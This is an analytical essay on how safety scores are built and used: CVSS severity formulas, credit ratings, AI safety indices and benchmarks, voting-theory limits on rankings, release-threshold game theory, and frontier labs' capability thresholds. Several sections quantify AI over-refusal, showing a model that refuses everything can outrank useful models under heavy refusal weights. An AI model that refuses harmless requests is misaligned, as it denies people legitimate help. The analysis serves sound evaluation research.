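Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Passi and Jackson (2018) quote the phrase in *Trust in Data Science*, a study of an American e-commerce company where Passi worked as a data scientist for six months. They found that a good performance figure rarely settled whether colleagues trusted a model, because data scientists, managers and analysts had different criteria and had to argue about it. This fits Porter's theory fairly well, since people who can question each other in person don't have to rely on the number alone. A customer or regulator outside an AI laboratory usually can't question its staff this way.

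### A severity score for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a good test of both ideas. It rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. A US government advisory council published the first version in 2005, when software companies were still rating flaws on their own scales. FIRST, a nonprofit organisation for computer security teams, took it over the same year. A security manager with products from fifty companies could now put all the products' flaws in one list. Porter would have predicted that strangers would want roughly this.

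In version 3.1, an analyst rates each flaw on eight points. Four concern how easy an attack is, such as whether it works over the internet or requires physical access. Three concern what the attacker gains: the power to read secret data (a loss of confidentiality, C), to alter data (integrity, I) or to make the system unusable (availability, A). The eighth is whether the damage can spread to other components. Each rating has a fixed number, and if the damage can't spread, a formula combines them as follows:

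- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- exploitability = 8.22 × the product of the four ease-of-attack ratings
- score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If the flaw has no impact at all, the score is simply 0.

One flaw lets an attacker read everything on a server but change nothing. Another lets an attacker crash the server but read nothing. Anyone on the internet can exploit either flaw easily, without an account and without tricking a user. A high loss of confidentiality and a high loss of availability each have a value of 0.56, so both flaws have an impact of 3.60. Both also have an exploitability of 3.89, which gives them the same score of 7.5. A newspaper that has to protect its sources would much rather have the second flaw, while a factory whose machines depend on the server might well prefer the first.

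The constants came from expert opinion, though they look like measurements. The committee that maintains CVSS sorted real flaws into severity groups and chose numbers that reproduced the sorting. The role of opinion is more obvious in version 4.0. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the developers grouped about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets and ranked the sets by asking experts to compare examples from them. They then asked experts where to put the boundaries between severity levels so that the levels would stay compatible with earlier versions. A score from 0 to 10 with one decimal place has 101 possible values, so on average about 150,000 combinations share each one.

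Revising the scale can change a flaw's score a great deal. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014, let attackers read passwords and secret keys from the memory of a large share of the world's web servers. It scored 5.0 under version 2 of CVSS and 7.5 under version 3, which moves it from "medium" to "high" in the bands published by the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

### From severity to risk

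CVSS measures severity, which is how bad a flaw could be. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what the attacker would find. A severe flaw on an unused computer in a locked cupboard poses very little risk. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, the published "base" score reflects the worst case for both until someone supplies better information, which the organisation using the software is supposed to do. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* warns that skipping this step may lead people to fix the wrong things first.

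Many organisations skip the adjustments because the base score is free and ready-made, while adjusting it takes work for every flaw on every system. Other institutions also built rules on the base score. To comply with the payment card industry's security standard, merchants had to show that none of their computers had a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more. The card companies couldn't send an expert to judge the risk in every shop, so they used a severity score to set the limit on acceptable risk.

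Some of the sharpest criticism of CVSS came from people involved in it. In *Desperately Seeking Severity*, a set of slides, CVSS committee member Manion (2017) writes, "I feel bad criticizing CVSS, really." TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where Manion worked, thought too many organisations treated base scores as a measure of their own risk. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* argues that the formula has no proper justification and that the scores don't correlate with which flaws attackers actually exploit. Risk analysts normally multiply the size of a harm by its probability, but CVSS adds impact to ease of attack, so a flaw that is easy to exploit can get a fairly high score even if it does little damage.

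The ratings that go into the formula can also change when the same person rates a flaw twice. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports that 68% of the 59 evaluators in a follow-up survey gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had before. Most evaluators knew that CVSS had problems but still found it useful. Porter's theory helps explain why, since people can use a shared score to agree on which flaw to fix first even if they doubt its accuracy.

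In a draft report, NIST (2022) asked whether the formula in version 3 matched the opinions of the people who maintain it. The final version, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, by Mell, Spring and colleagues, concluded that it did so closely, though not perfectly, with an average difference of about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. This helps answer the charge that the constants are arbitrary, but the experts could still be wrong about which flaws will cause damage. NIST's draft asked readers to suggest data that could provide "ground truth" for checking the scores.

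FIRST responded mostly by explaining the score better. In its documents for version 3.1, it emphasised that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Version 4.0 introduced separate labels, such as "CVSS-B" for a base score alone and "CVSS-BTE" for one that includes information about threats and the local environment. The labels show readers what a score contains, but they don't help a merchant whose auditor looks only at base scores. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon group that Manion belonged to, has since written a version of CVSS 4.0 as a set of decision tables that give a level such as "medium" or "high" instead of a numerical score.

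### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 combines five sets of tests. Four are adapted from public evaluations: FORTRESS, OR-Bench, Iris Safety and CyberSecEval, which concerns cyberattacks. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models keep refusing under common jailbreaks.

The tests measure two rates for each model: the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests on the same subjects it answers. Artificial Analysis combines them in what it calls a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives more weight to the first because the harms are serious.

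How much more heavily matters a good deal. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If w is the weight on refusals and the mean is an ordinary weighted average, then:

- score of A = 98w + 70(1 − w)
- score of B = 90w + 95(1 − w)

A leads by 8 points on refusals and trails by 25 on harmless requests, so it has the higher combined score only if 8w is greater than 25(1 − w), which means w must be above 25/33, or about 76%. The table also includes a third model that refuses everything.

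| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.0 | 92.5 | 50.0 |
| 70% | 89.6 | 91.5 | 70.0 |
| 80% | 92.4 | 91.0 | 80.0 |
| 95% | 96.6 | 90.3 | 95.0 |

A "refusal-weighted" mean presumably gives refusals more than half the weight, but either model could still score higher, depending on the exact weight. If the weight is above about 90%, the model that refuses everything scores higher than B, even though it is useless.

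Changing the weights can also reorder real models. The original *FORTRESS* paper gives each model an average risk score, from 0 to 100, and an over-refusal score. Lower is better for both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14.09 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, while OpenAI's o1 had 21.69 and 5.2. In a weighted average of the two scores, Claude beats o1 only if risk has more than about 69% of the weight. DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest risk score (78.05) and the lowest over-refusal score (0.06), would beat both if risk had less than about 8%. Scale AI avoids choosing a weight on its FORTRESS leaderboard by ranking models on risk alone and printing the over-refusal score in brackets.

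### What a weight means

A weight has to account for how bad each mistake is and how often the chance to make it comes up. If model A fails to refuse 2% of harmful requests and refuses 30% of harmless ones, while model B fails to refuse 10% and refuses 5%, the choice between them depends on how common harmful requests are. If half of all requests were harmful, someone who preferred A would have to think that failing to refuse a harmful request was at least 3.1 times as bad as refusing a harmless one (25/8). If one request in 1,000 were harmful, then over a million requests A would fail to refuse 80 fewer harmful requests than B but would refuse about 250,000 more harmless ones. Someone who preferred A would then have to think that each failure to refuse was more than 3,100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

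These figures overstate the downside of choosing A, because the harmless requests in such a test are written to resemble harmful ones, and ordinary requests mostly don't. Many people would still accept a ratio of 3,100 to one for instructions that could help to cause an epidemic, but hardly anyone would for rude jokes. The right weight therefore depends on the type of harm and on who the product is for, such as schools or professional biologists.

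There are other ways to combine two rates. HiveTrace runs a leaderboard for guardrails, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, and uses the harmonic mean, as the F1 score does:

H = 2 × caught × passed / (caught + passed)

Here "caught" is the share of harmful content that the filter stops, and "passed" is the share of safe content it lets through. The harmonic mean is pulled towards the lower of the two, so a filter that blocks everything or passes everything scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. If we treat refusals of harmful requests as "caught" and answers to harmless requests as "passed", model A gets 81.7% and model B gets 92.4%. Using the harmonic mean is still a choice of values, and in this form it treats the two kinds of mistake as equally important.

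### AILuminate's grades

Version 1.0 of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, has 12 hazard categories: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. A written standard defines what counts as a violation in each. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025.

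The English benchmark has about 24,000 prompts. MLCommons set aside half for practice and keeps the other half hidden for official tests. A set of language models judges whether each reply violates the standard. MLCommons then compares the share of violations with the share from a reference system, which it built from the best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and 15 billion is small by current standards.

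| Grade | Share of replies that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |

If the reference system violates the standard in 2% of its replies, a chatbot that does so in 0.9% is "very good". If MLCommons replaced the reference with a safer one whose rate was 0.5%, the same chatbot would have 1.8 times as many violations as the reference, and its grade would fall to "fair". This needn't be a mistake, since what people can reasonably expect of a product changes over time, but a buyer who reads "very good" as a fixed level of safety will misunderstand it. Only the top grade has a fixed limit, so it alone comes close to the absolute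 level that the policy researchers interviewed by Hardy and colleagues wanted.

Relative grades also let MLCommons avoid deciding how many violations society should tolerate, because it can instead ask whether a product does better than small models that anyone can download. The five grades are easier for a buyer to use than a percentage, but they discard more information. Two chatbots with violation rates of 1.1% and 2.9% would both be "good" against the 2% reference, though the second fails more than twice as often as the first.

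### What an average hides

Suppose an index covers ten kinds of harm and gives each the same weight. Model C refuses 99% of harmful requests in nine categories but only 60% of those about biological weapons. Model D refuses 95% in all ten. C's average is 95.1% and D's is 95.0%, so C ranks first, although it fails to refuse requests about biological weapons eight times as often as D.

The harmonic mean would put D ahead of C by 95.0% to 93.0%, and scoring each model by its worst category would put D ahead by 95% to 60%. HiveTrace applies the harmonic mean to related sets of tests so that easy sets can't hide a poor result. But neither method accounts for severity. Both would give C the same score if its weak category were insults instead of biological weapons. To score the two cases differently, someone has to decide how much worse a biological weapon is than an insult.

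A pooled failure rate can hide a concentration of failures in one category, even when the standard is very strict. If a test has 12 categories with 1,000 prompts in each, a system could fail on 12 prompts about child sexual exploitation and on none of the other 11,988. Its overall failure rate would be 0.1%, low enough to count as "excellent" on AILuminate's scale, but its rate in that category would be 1.2%. A careful buyer would find the problem in the separate hazard grades.

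Scores commonly differ widely between categories. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, tested commercial models in ten areas and found average scores per model from 52.4% to 86.2%. Scores differed much more between areas, averaging 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Contreras works for Aymara, which sells such tests. A strict policy on impersonation could also account for part of the low score. Even so, a customer who handles personal records would learn very little from any model's overall average.

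People can also weight harms without noticing. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages six tests onto a scale from 0 to 100. This gives each test a sixth of the weight, so if several tests measure much the same thing, that thing will dominate the index. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for such overlap across eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the underlying abilities that explain differences in students' performance, and how much each question reveals about those abilities.

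Three factors explained most of the differences between the models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. An index with four tests of strict refusal and two of truthfulness would give refusal two thirds of the weight, even if its designers only meant to treat all six tests equally. The results also suggest that one number can't describe a model's safety very well. If a single property had explained most of the variation, the choice of tests to average would hardly have mattered.

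### When the tests disagree about the order

Combining only the order of the models on each test, instead of their scores, might avoid these weights. Economists have studied the same problem in elections where voters rank candidates. Here, each test corresponds to a voter and each model to a candidate.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | X | Y | Z |
| Self-harm | Y | Z | X |
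| Cyberattacks | Z | X | Y |

Model X beats model Y on two of the three tests, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. So whichever model is ranked first overall, another model beats it on two of the three tests.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings can avoid every difficulty of this kind. If there are at least three models and two tests, no method can meet all of these conditions:

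- It always produces a consistent overall ranking, however the tests rank the models.
- If every test ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the tests order those two.
- No single test always decides the result.

Most practical methods give up the third condition. Suppose P beats Q on weapons and self-harm, and Q beats P on cyberattacks. P has the better average rank. Then two more models join the leaderboard, ranking below both P and Q on the first two tests and between them on cyberattacks. P's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, and Q's are 2, 2 and 1, so Q has the better average even though neither model has changed.

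Zhang and Hardt, in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), looked for this kind of instability in existing AI benchmarks. They found that the more the model rankings differed between a benchmark's tests, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should have been irrelevant. This is a problem for safety indices, which are usually created to cover many different harms.

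Averaging the scores themselves, as Artificial Analysis does, avoids Arrow's theorem because scores also show how far apart the models are. But the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if points on different scales can't be compared. For the average to mean anything, someone has to decide how a percentage point on a test of weapons compares with one on a test of insults. The two aren't equivalent just because both tests use percentages.

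### Harms that are left off the scale

A harm that no test covers has a weight of zero in the combined number. Artificial Analysis developed the Safety Index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and the list of risks that accompanies it has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias. The list gives 15 examples across these areas, but the first version of the index covers only four: offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. It leaves data protection, human–AI interaction and bias entirely for later.

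Artificial Analysis says it left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy because so much depends on context. These reasons are sensible, but they don't explain why it also postponed non-consensual sexual imagery and the theft of AI models, which hardly anyone defends. Presumably there were practical difficulties too.

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Bowker and Star call headings such as "other" and "none of the above" residual categories. One of their main examples is the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors and governments use to record causes of death. It covers causes of death common in rich industrial countries in much more detail than those common elsewhere. A death in a residual category is still counted, but a health ministry learns very little from it about what to prevent. The index leaves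 out the harms marked "future scope" entirely, so they aren't counted even as "other".

Whoever draws up a list of risks has a lot of influence over what people later call safe. Artificial Analysis names 26 partners for its list, including NVIDIA and Microsoft. All are companies except MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents Microsoft and NVIDIA's shared risk categories as a tool for businesses that use open models. A company worried about hackers and lawsuits will find the list useful, but a group that represents patients or job applicants might have put bias first.

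Other organisations have made quite different lists. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an equally weighted index whose research covers sympathy for authoritarian politics, the falsification of history and support for restricting human rights. Artificial Analysis would class almost all of this as a matter of judgement. Kaiyom and colleagues used six risk categories for HELM Safety: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats fairness and privacy as dimensions of responsible AI alongside safety. A model could rank first on one of these lists and last on another without either result being wrong.

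Gaps also appear within the categories an index covers. *The Benchmark Trap* cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. The popular benchmarks came mainly from elite Western institutions. The paper also cites experiments showing that when a benchmark covers subjects unevenly and reports only an average, the average hides weaknesses on the less common subjects. If 2% of the prompts in a safety test are in Swahili, a model that fails all of them loses only two percentage points, and a test with no Swahili prompts would miss the weakness entirely.

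Cultural knowledge matters as well as language. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* tested models that can interpret pictures. The best, GPT-5.2, gave safe responses 92.14% of the time overall, but scores fell as low as 44% on memes whose harmful meaning depends on knowing a particular culture. Someone in the group that such a meme attacks would probably care much more about the second figure.

Reuel and colleagues, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2026), examined how 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 183 later evaluations, covered matters such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of workers. The developers' own reporting was thin, and on bias and the environment it had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they could not fill all the gaps, because only the companies know where their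 training data came from or how they treat the people who moderate content. Developers said in interviews that they tended to give such disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a regulator required them. An index that averages existing results will therefore have the same gaps.

### Starting with what nearly everyone condemns

Artificial Analysis argues that by starting with harms that have "no legitimate use" and that nearly everyone condemns, it can set a baseline for the industry to build on. This is a sensible place to start. Almost nobody wants a model to help make a nerve agent, so a low score is bad news for readers of any politics. A German regulator and an Indian hospital can both use the result without first agreeing about free speech. These are also the harms where a single failure could do the most damage.

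Measuring contested harms badly could be worse than waiting to measure them. *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis (Johnson, 2026), criticises benchmarks that judge models by one set of values. One example is a chart from a 2022 Anthropic paper that combined helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into a single accuracy score. Johnson instead gives a language model questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and compares its answers with those of each country. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands. This shows whose views the model resembles and lets readers decide whether that is a fault. Such a result is hard to turn into a percentage to add to an index.

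It is less clear than the argument suggests which cases count as harms that nearly everyone condemns. Nearly everyone condemns attacks on hospitals' computers, but security staff write attack code to test their own systems. Self-harm raises similar problems, and OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about more than a fifth of the replies they rated. Graders would have to make fewer judgements for an index of this kind than for an index of bias, but they would still have to make some.

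AILuminate also shows that a benchmark can include privacy, defamation and hate from the start. Its designers wrote down what would count as a violation, which gives people specific definitions to dispute. A practical reason to include these harms early is that the 20 models that Contreras tested did worst on privacy. If that result holds more widely, the harms that Artificial Analysis has postponed include some of the ones its readers are most likely to encounter.

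The narrow scope would cause less confusion under a narrower name. "Safety Index" suggests a judgement on the whole of safety, but the first version measures how well models tell harmful requests from harmless ones in a few very serious areas. Artificial Analysis explains this in its launch article, but somebody copying the ranking into a slide can easily leave the explanation out. When bias and privacy are added to the average later, models' scores will change even if the models stay the same, a problem that Heartbleed's two scores illustrate. Anyone comparing the new scores with those of December 2026 will need to know that the scale has changed.

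## Scores as conditions for release and regulation

A change of scale matters more once a rule includes a specific number. The payment card industry's limit of 4.0 for software flaws was a threshold, meaning a level of a score or finding that triggers a decision. A shop passed if its worst flaw scored 3.9 but failed if it scored 4.0. AI companies and governments now use thresholds to help decide which models to release. Finance has used credit ratings as thresholds for much longer.

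### Opinions that became licences

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, given as a letter grade. John Moody began publishing grades for American railway bonds in 1909, and investors bought his books because they found them useful. On the scale his company, Moody's, uses today, Aaa is the best grade and Baa is the lowest that counts as "investment grade".

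Regulators later wrote these opinions into their rules. In 1936 US banking regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers keep less spare capital against highly rated bonds, and it recognised only a few agencies' ratings for this purpose. Star described this step, in which administrators turn a shared object into a standard.

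The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that rules tied to credit ratings let rating agencies sell access to regulated buyers, which he called a "regulatory license". The agencies could prosper this way whether or not their opinions were any good. Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 million. With an investment-grade rating, it can sell its bonds to banks and pension funds and pay 5% interest. Without one, it has to find other buyers and pay 6%. The rating saves the company $1 million a year, so it would pay an agency for the grade even if every investor already knew its finances perfectly.

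Kisgen and Strahan tested part of this argument in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010). The SEC recognised a Canadian agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, in 2003. The agency had been publishing ratings for years, so recognition gave investors no new information about the companies it rated. Yet borrowing costs then fell for companies that it rated more favourably than its competitors did, by about 0.39 percentage points for each step on the rating scale.

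Ratings do contain information, and Partnoy's argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. In 1982 Moody's divided its grades more finely, for example by splitting A into A1, A2 and A3. Regulators ignored the new subdivisions, but Kliger and Sarig found in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (2000) that bond prices moved in the direction of the finer grades, so investors evidently learned something from them. A grade can be both an informative opinion and a licence, and an outsider will have trouble telling which one a borrower is paying for.

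### One letter, several default rates

A rule that refers to "investment grade" works only if the grade means roughly the same thing for every kind of debt, and it didn't. In 2008 a committee of the US House of Representatives published Moody's figures for how often borrowers with each grade had defaulted.

| Grade | Municipal bonds | Corporate bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Aaa | 0.00% | 0.52% |
| Aa | 0.06% | 0.52% |
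| A | 0.03% | 1.29% |
| Baa | 0.13% | 4.64% |

Towns and states with the lowest investment-grade rating had defaulted less often than companies with the highest. Moody's deliberately used a separate scale for municipal bonds because their buyers wanted finer distinctions between very safe borrowers. That was reasonable for those buyers, but a rule or an investor that treated the same letter grade on both scales as equivalent would greatly overstate a town's risk.

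The error was in the opposite direction for collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds divided into slices that absorb losses in turn. According to Moody's figures for periods ending in 2005, 2.2% of corporate bonds graded Baa defaulted within five years, compared with 24% of the Baa slices. A bank that treated the two grades as equal took about eleven times the default risk with the slices. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

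Among corporate bonds, lower credit ratings went with more defaults, so the ratings were a decent guide to relative risk. But financial regulators treated a given rating as certifying the same level of safety for very different products. An AI regulator could repeat the mistake by accepting a 1% failure rate from both a chatbot that takes restaurant bookings and an agent that runs laboratory equipment.

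### Taking ratings out of the rules

After the 2008 crisis, Congress tried to end the regulatory role of credit ratings through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to replace the ratings in every rule that relied on them with another standard of creditworthiness. Banking regulators redefined "investment grade" as an adequate capacity to meet financial commitments for the life of the investment, so a bank now has to judge this itself. State insurance regulators had already begun paying the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses on insurers' mortgage securities directly.

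Dodd-Frank also exposed rating agencies to more legal liability when a bond's sales documents quoted their ratings, so the agencies refused permission to quote them. But an SEC rule required the ratings in the documents for many asset-backed bonds, and issuers briefly stopped selling new ones. Within days the SEC's staff said they would not enforce the requirement.

Removing a score from the law doesn't remove it from contracts and habits. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017), Partnoy complained that investors still relied on ratings far too much. Fund managers had written ratings into their own investment guidelines, and no statute required them to stop.

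### Two laboratories and one threshold

Thresholds can nevertheless help rivals cooperate. Suppose two laboratories have each built a powerful but risky model and must each decide whether to release it. If both hold back, they avoid an accident and each gets a payoff of 4. If both release, each gets 2. If only one releases, it gets 3, and the other gets 0 because it loses customers and still faces the danger.

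| A laboratory's payoff | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | 0 |
| Release | 3 | 2 |

Each laboratory does best by matching the other. Both prefer that neither releases, but holding alone is the worst result, so a laboratory that is unsure of its rival may release. If p is the probability that the rival holds, then holding is worth 4p on average, and releasing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding is better only when 4p is greater than 2 + p, or when p is above two thirds.

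A public threshold can give each laboratory confidence that the other will withhold a dangerous model. If both announce that they will withhold any model that fails a particular test, each knows what the other intends and knows that the other knows this. They do not have to agree on why the model is dangerous. A laboratory that expects its rival to withhold such a model does best by doing the same, so the arrangement does not depend on punishment.

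The test also has to be reliable. Suppose the rival is completely sincere, but its test catches a risky model only 60% of the time. The rival then holds with probability 0.6, which is below two thirds, so releasing is the better choice even though both laboratories are honest. The same can happen if the laboratories use different graders or numbers of attempts and neither can be sure what the other's pass means.

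With different payoffs, each laboratory gets 3 if both hold and 1 if both release. A laboratory that holds alone still gets 0, but one that releases alone gets 5, perhaps because the first company to market wins most of the customers.

| A laboratory's payoff | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Release | 5 | 1 |

Each laboratory gets a higher payoff by releasing now, whatever its rival does: 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. Both therefore release and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding. Announcing a threshold doesn't change this, because each laboratory would still gain by ignoring it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, so the threshold has to be enforced. A penalty of more than 2 for releasing a model that failed the test would make holding the better choice whatever the rival did. If the regulator caught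 only half the violations, the penalty would have to be more than 4.

Repetition can sometimes replace a regulator. Suppose the laboratories expect to face this choice with every new model, and each will stop holding for good if the other ever breaks its word. A laboratory that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 each time, instead of 3 each time. If d is the weight it gives to the next release relative to the present one, holding pays when:

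3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

This works out to d of at least one half. A company that thinks one release could put it permanently ahead may give the next round much less weight than that. The arrangement also requires that each laboratory can see when the other has cheated.

### Changing what a release is worth

People who want more safety benchmarks have argued since at least 2022 that good ones could start a "race to the top". Companies want their systems to be impressive and safe, and their spending on safety depends partly on whether it impresses anyone. A respected benchmark lets a company show that it is ahead on safety, gives auditors something to check, and lets researchers compete even when their countries have poor political relations. In the second game, if customers avoided a company that failed the test, the payoff for releasing alone might fall from 5 to 2.5. Holding would then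 be the best reply to a rival that holds, and a shared threshold could work as it does in the first game.

The same reasoning suggests that companies won't build the right benchmarks on their own. A laboratory has little reason to promote a test that makes its model look bad, and it may prefer a weak test or none. Governments may have better motives but often lack the expertise, and one laboratory may distrust a benchmark made by another. These are good reasons for academics or a group of laboratories to build the tests. The same problems make competition less likely to improve safety by itself, since customers would have to know what the scores measured and reward the right one.

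In July 2026, FAR.AI proposed something closer to a rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it launched with its leaderboard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as a shared floor consisting only of defences that other developers already run in their products. A company that falls below it can't easily claim that the measures are impossible or ruinously expensive, because a competitor is already paying for them. FAR.AI's argument that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model" also explains the lone holder's payoff of 0, since an attacker whom one company turns away can use another's model.

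The standard makes compliance easier and failures more visible, but FAR.AI can't fine anybody. The standard would probably be enough if lagging companies mainly lacked information or feared acting alone. If they expect weaker safeguards to win them customers, someone with more power has to require minimum safeguards. A minimum based on current practice may also be too low for next year's models.

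Companies would also need a common way to measure compliance. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and for how often safeguards wrongly block harmless prompts.

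### Tests and judgement inside the laboratories

Laboratories have written their own thresholds since September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve that had published such policies by 2025. The thresholds mostly describe what a model could help someone do, rather than setting a maximum score.

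Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is currently the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

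Anthropic uses numerical thresholds at an earlier stage. In its September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, it called a result "notable" if the model scored above 0.80 on long virology tasks or reached the experts' average of 0.221 on virology questions with images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two of the long tasks and 0.58 on the image questions. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" have crossed the CB-1 threshold, but treated it as if it had.

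Some of these scores are also too unstable to support fine distinctions. After Anthropic updated the software for the virology questions, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. With the old software, Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 had scored 0.56. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but if a rule had set the limit at 0.57, only Mythos 5 would have exceeded it with the new software and only Opus 5 with the old.

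The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI runs automated tests first and then slower studies with experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definite proof that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

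Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them, so that a warning comes before a model reaches the dangerous level. After an alert, the company assesses the model more closely and prepares its response. A model that has reached a critical level can go to general release only after a governance body approves a written argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

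AI companies recognize the problem with being the only one to hold back. OpenAI's framework says the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind notes that its measures will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, regardless of what competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. All three positions make sense when rivals might not hold back, but a promise with an exception like OpenAI's gives those rivals less confidence that the company will keep it.

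### The decision on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are one model with different safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. The company judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

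*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the main evidence. Teams had 16 hours to solve a difficult scientific problem with the help of Mythos 5.2, either on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or on rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of 16 on the rare earths problem said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

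Despite these figures, the other results suggest that the model is not close to replacing an expert. No report from these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team that already had phage experts. Anthropic found that the model still made subtle and frequent errors of judgement, such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overestimating how new a small variation was. The company concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at recognising which technical details mattered.

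Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but says that Anthropic should explain "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". It is unclear whether 30 working days would be enough if 15 isn't, or whether one report with a feasibility score of 6 would be enough or most of them would need to reach it. An outsider can understand the company's decision and still be unable to predict what results would change it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden advance before it happened. The results improve a little with each model, and someone may find a way around the remaining weaknesses after release.

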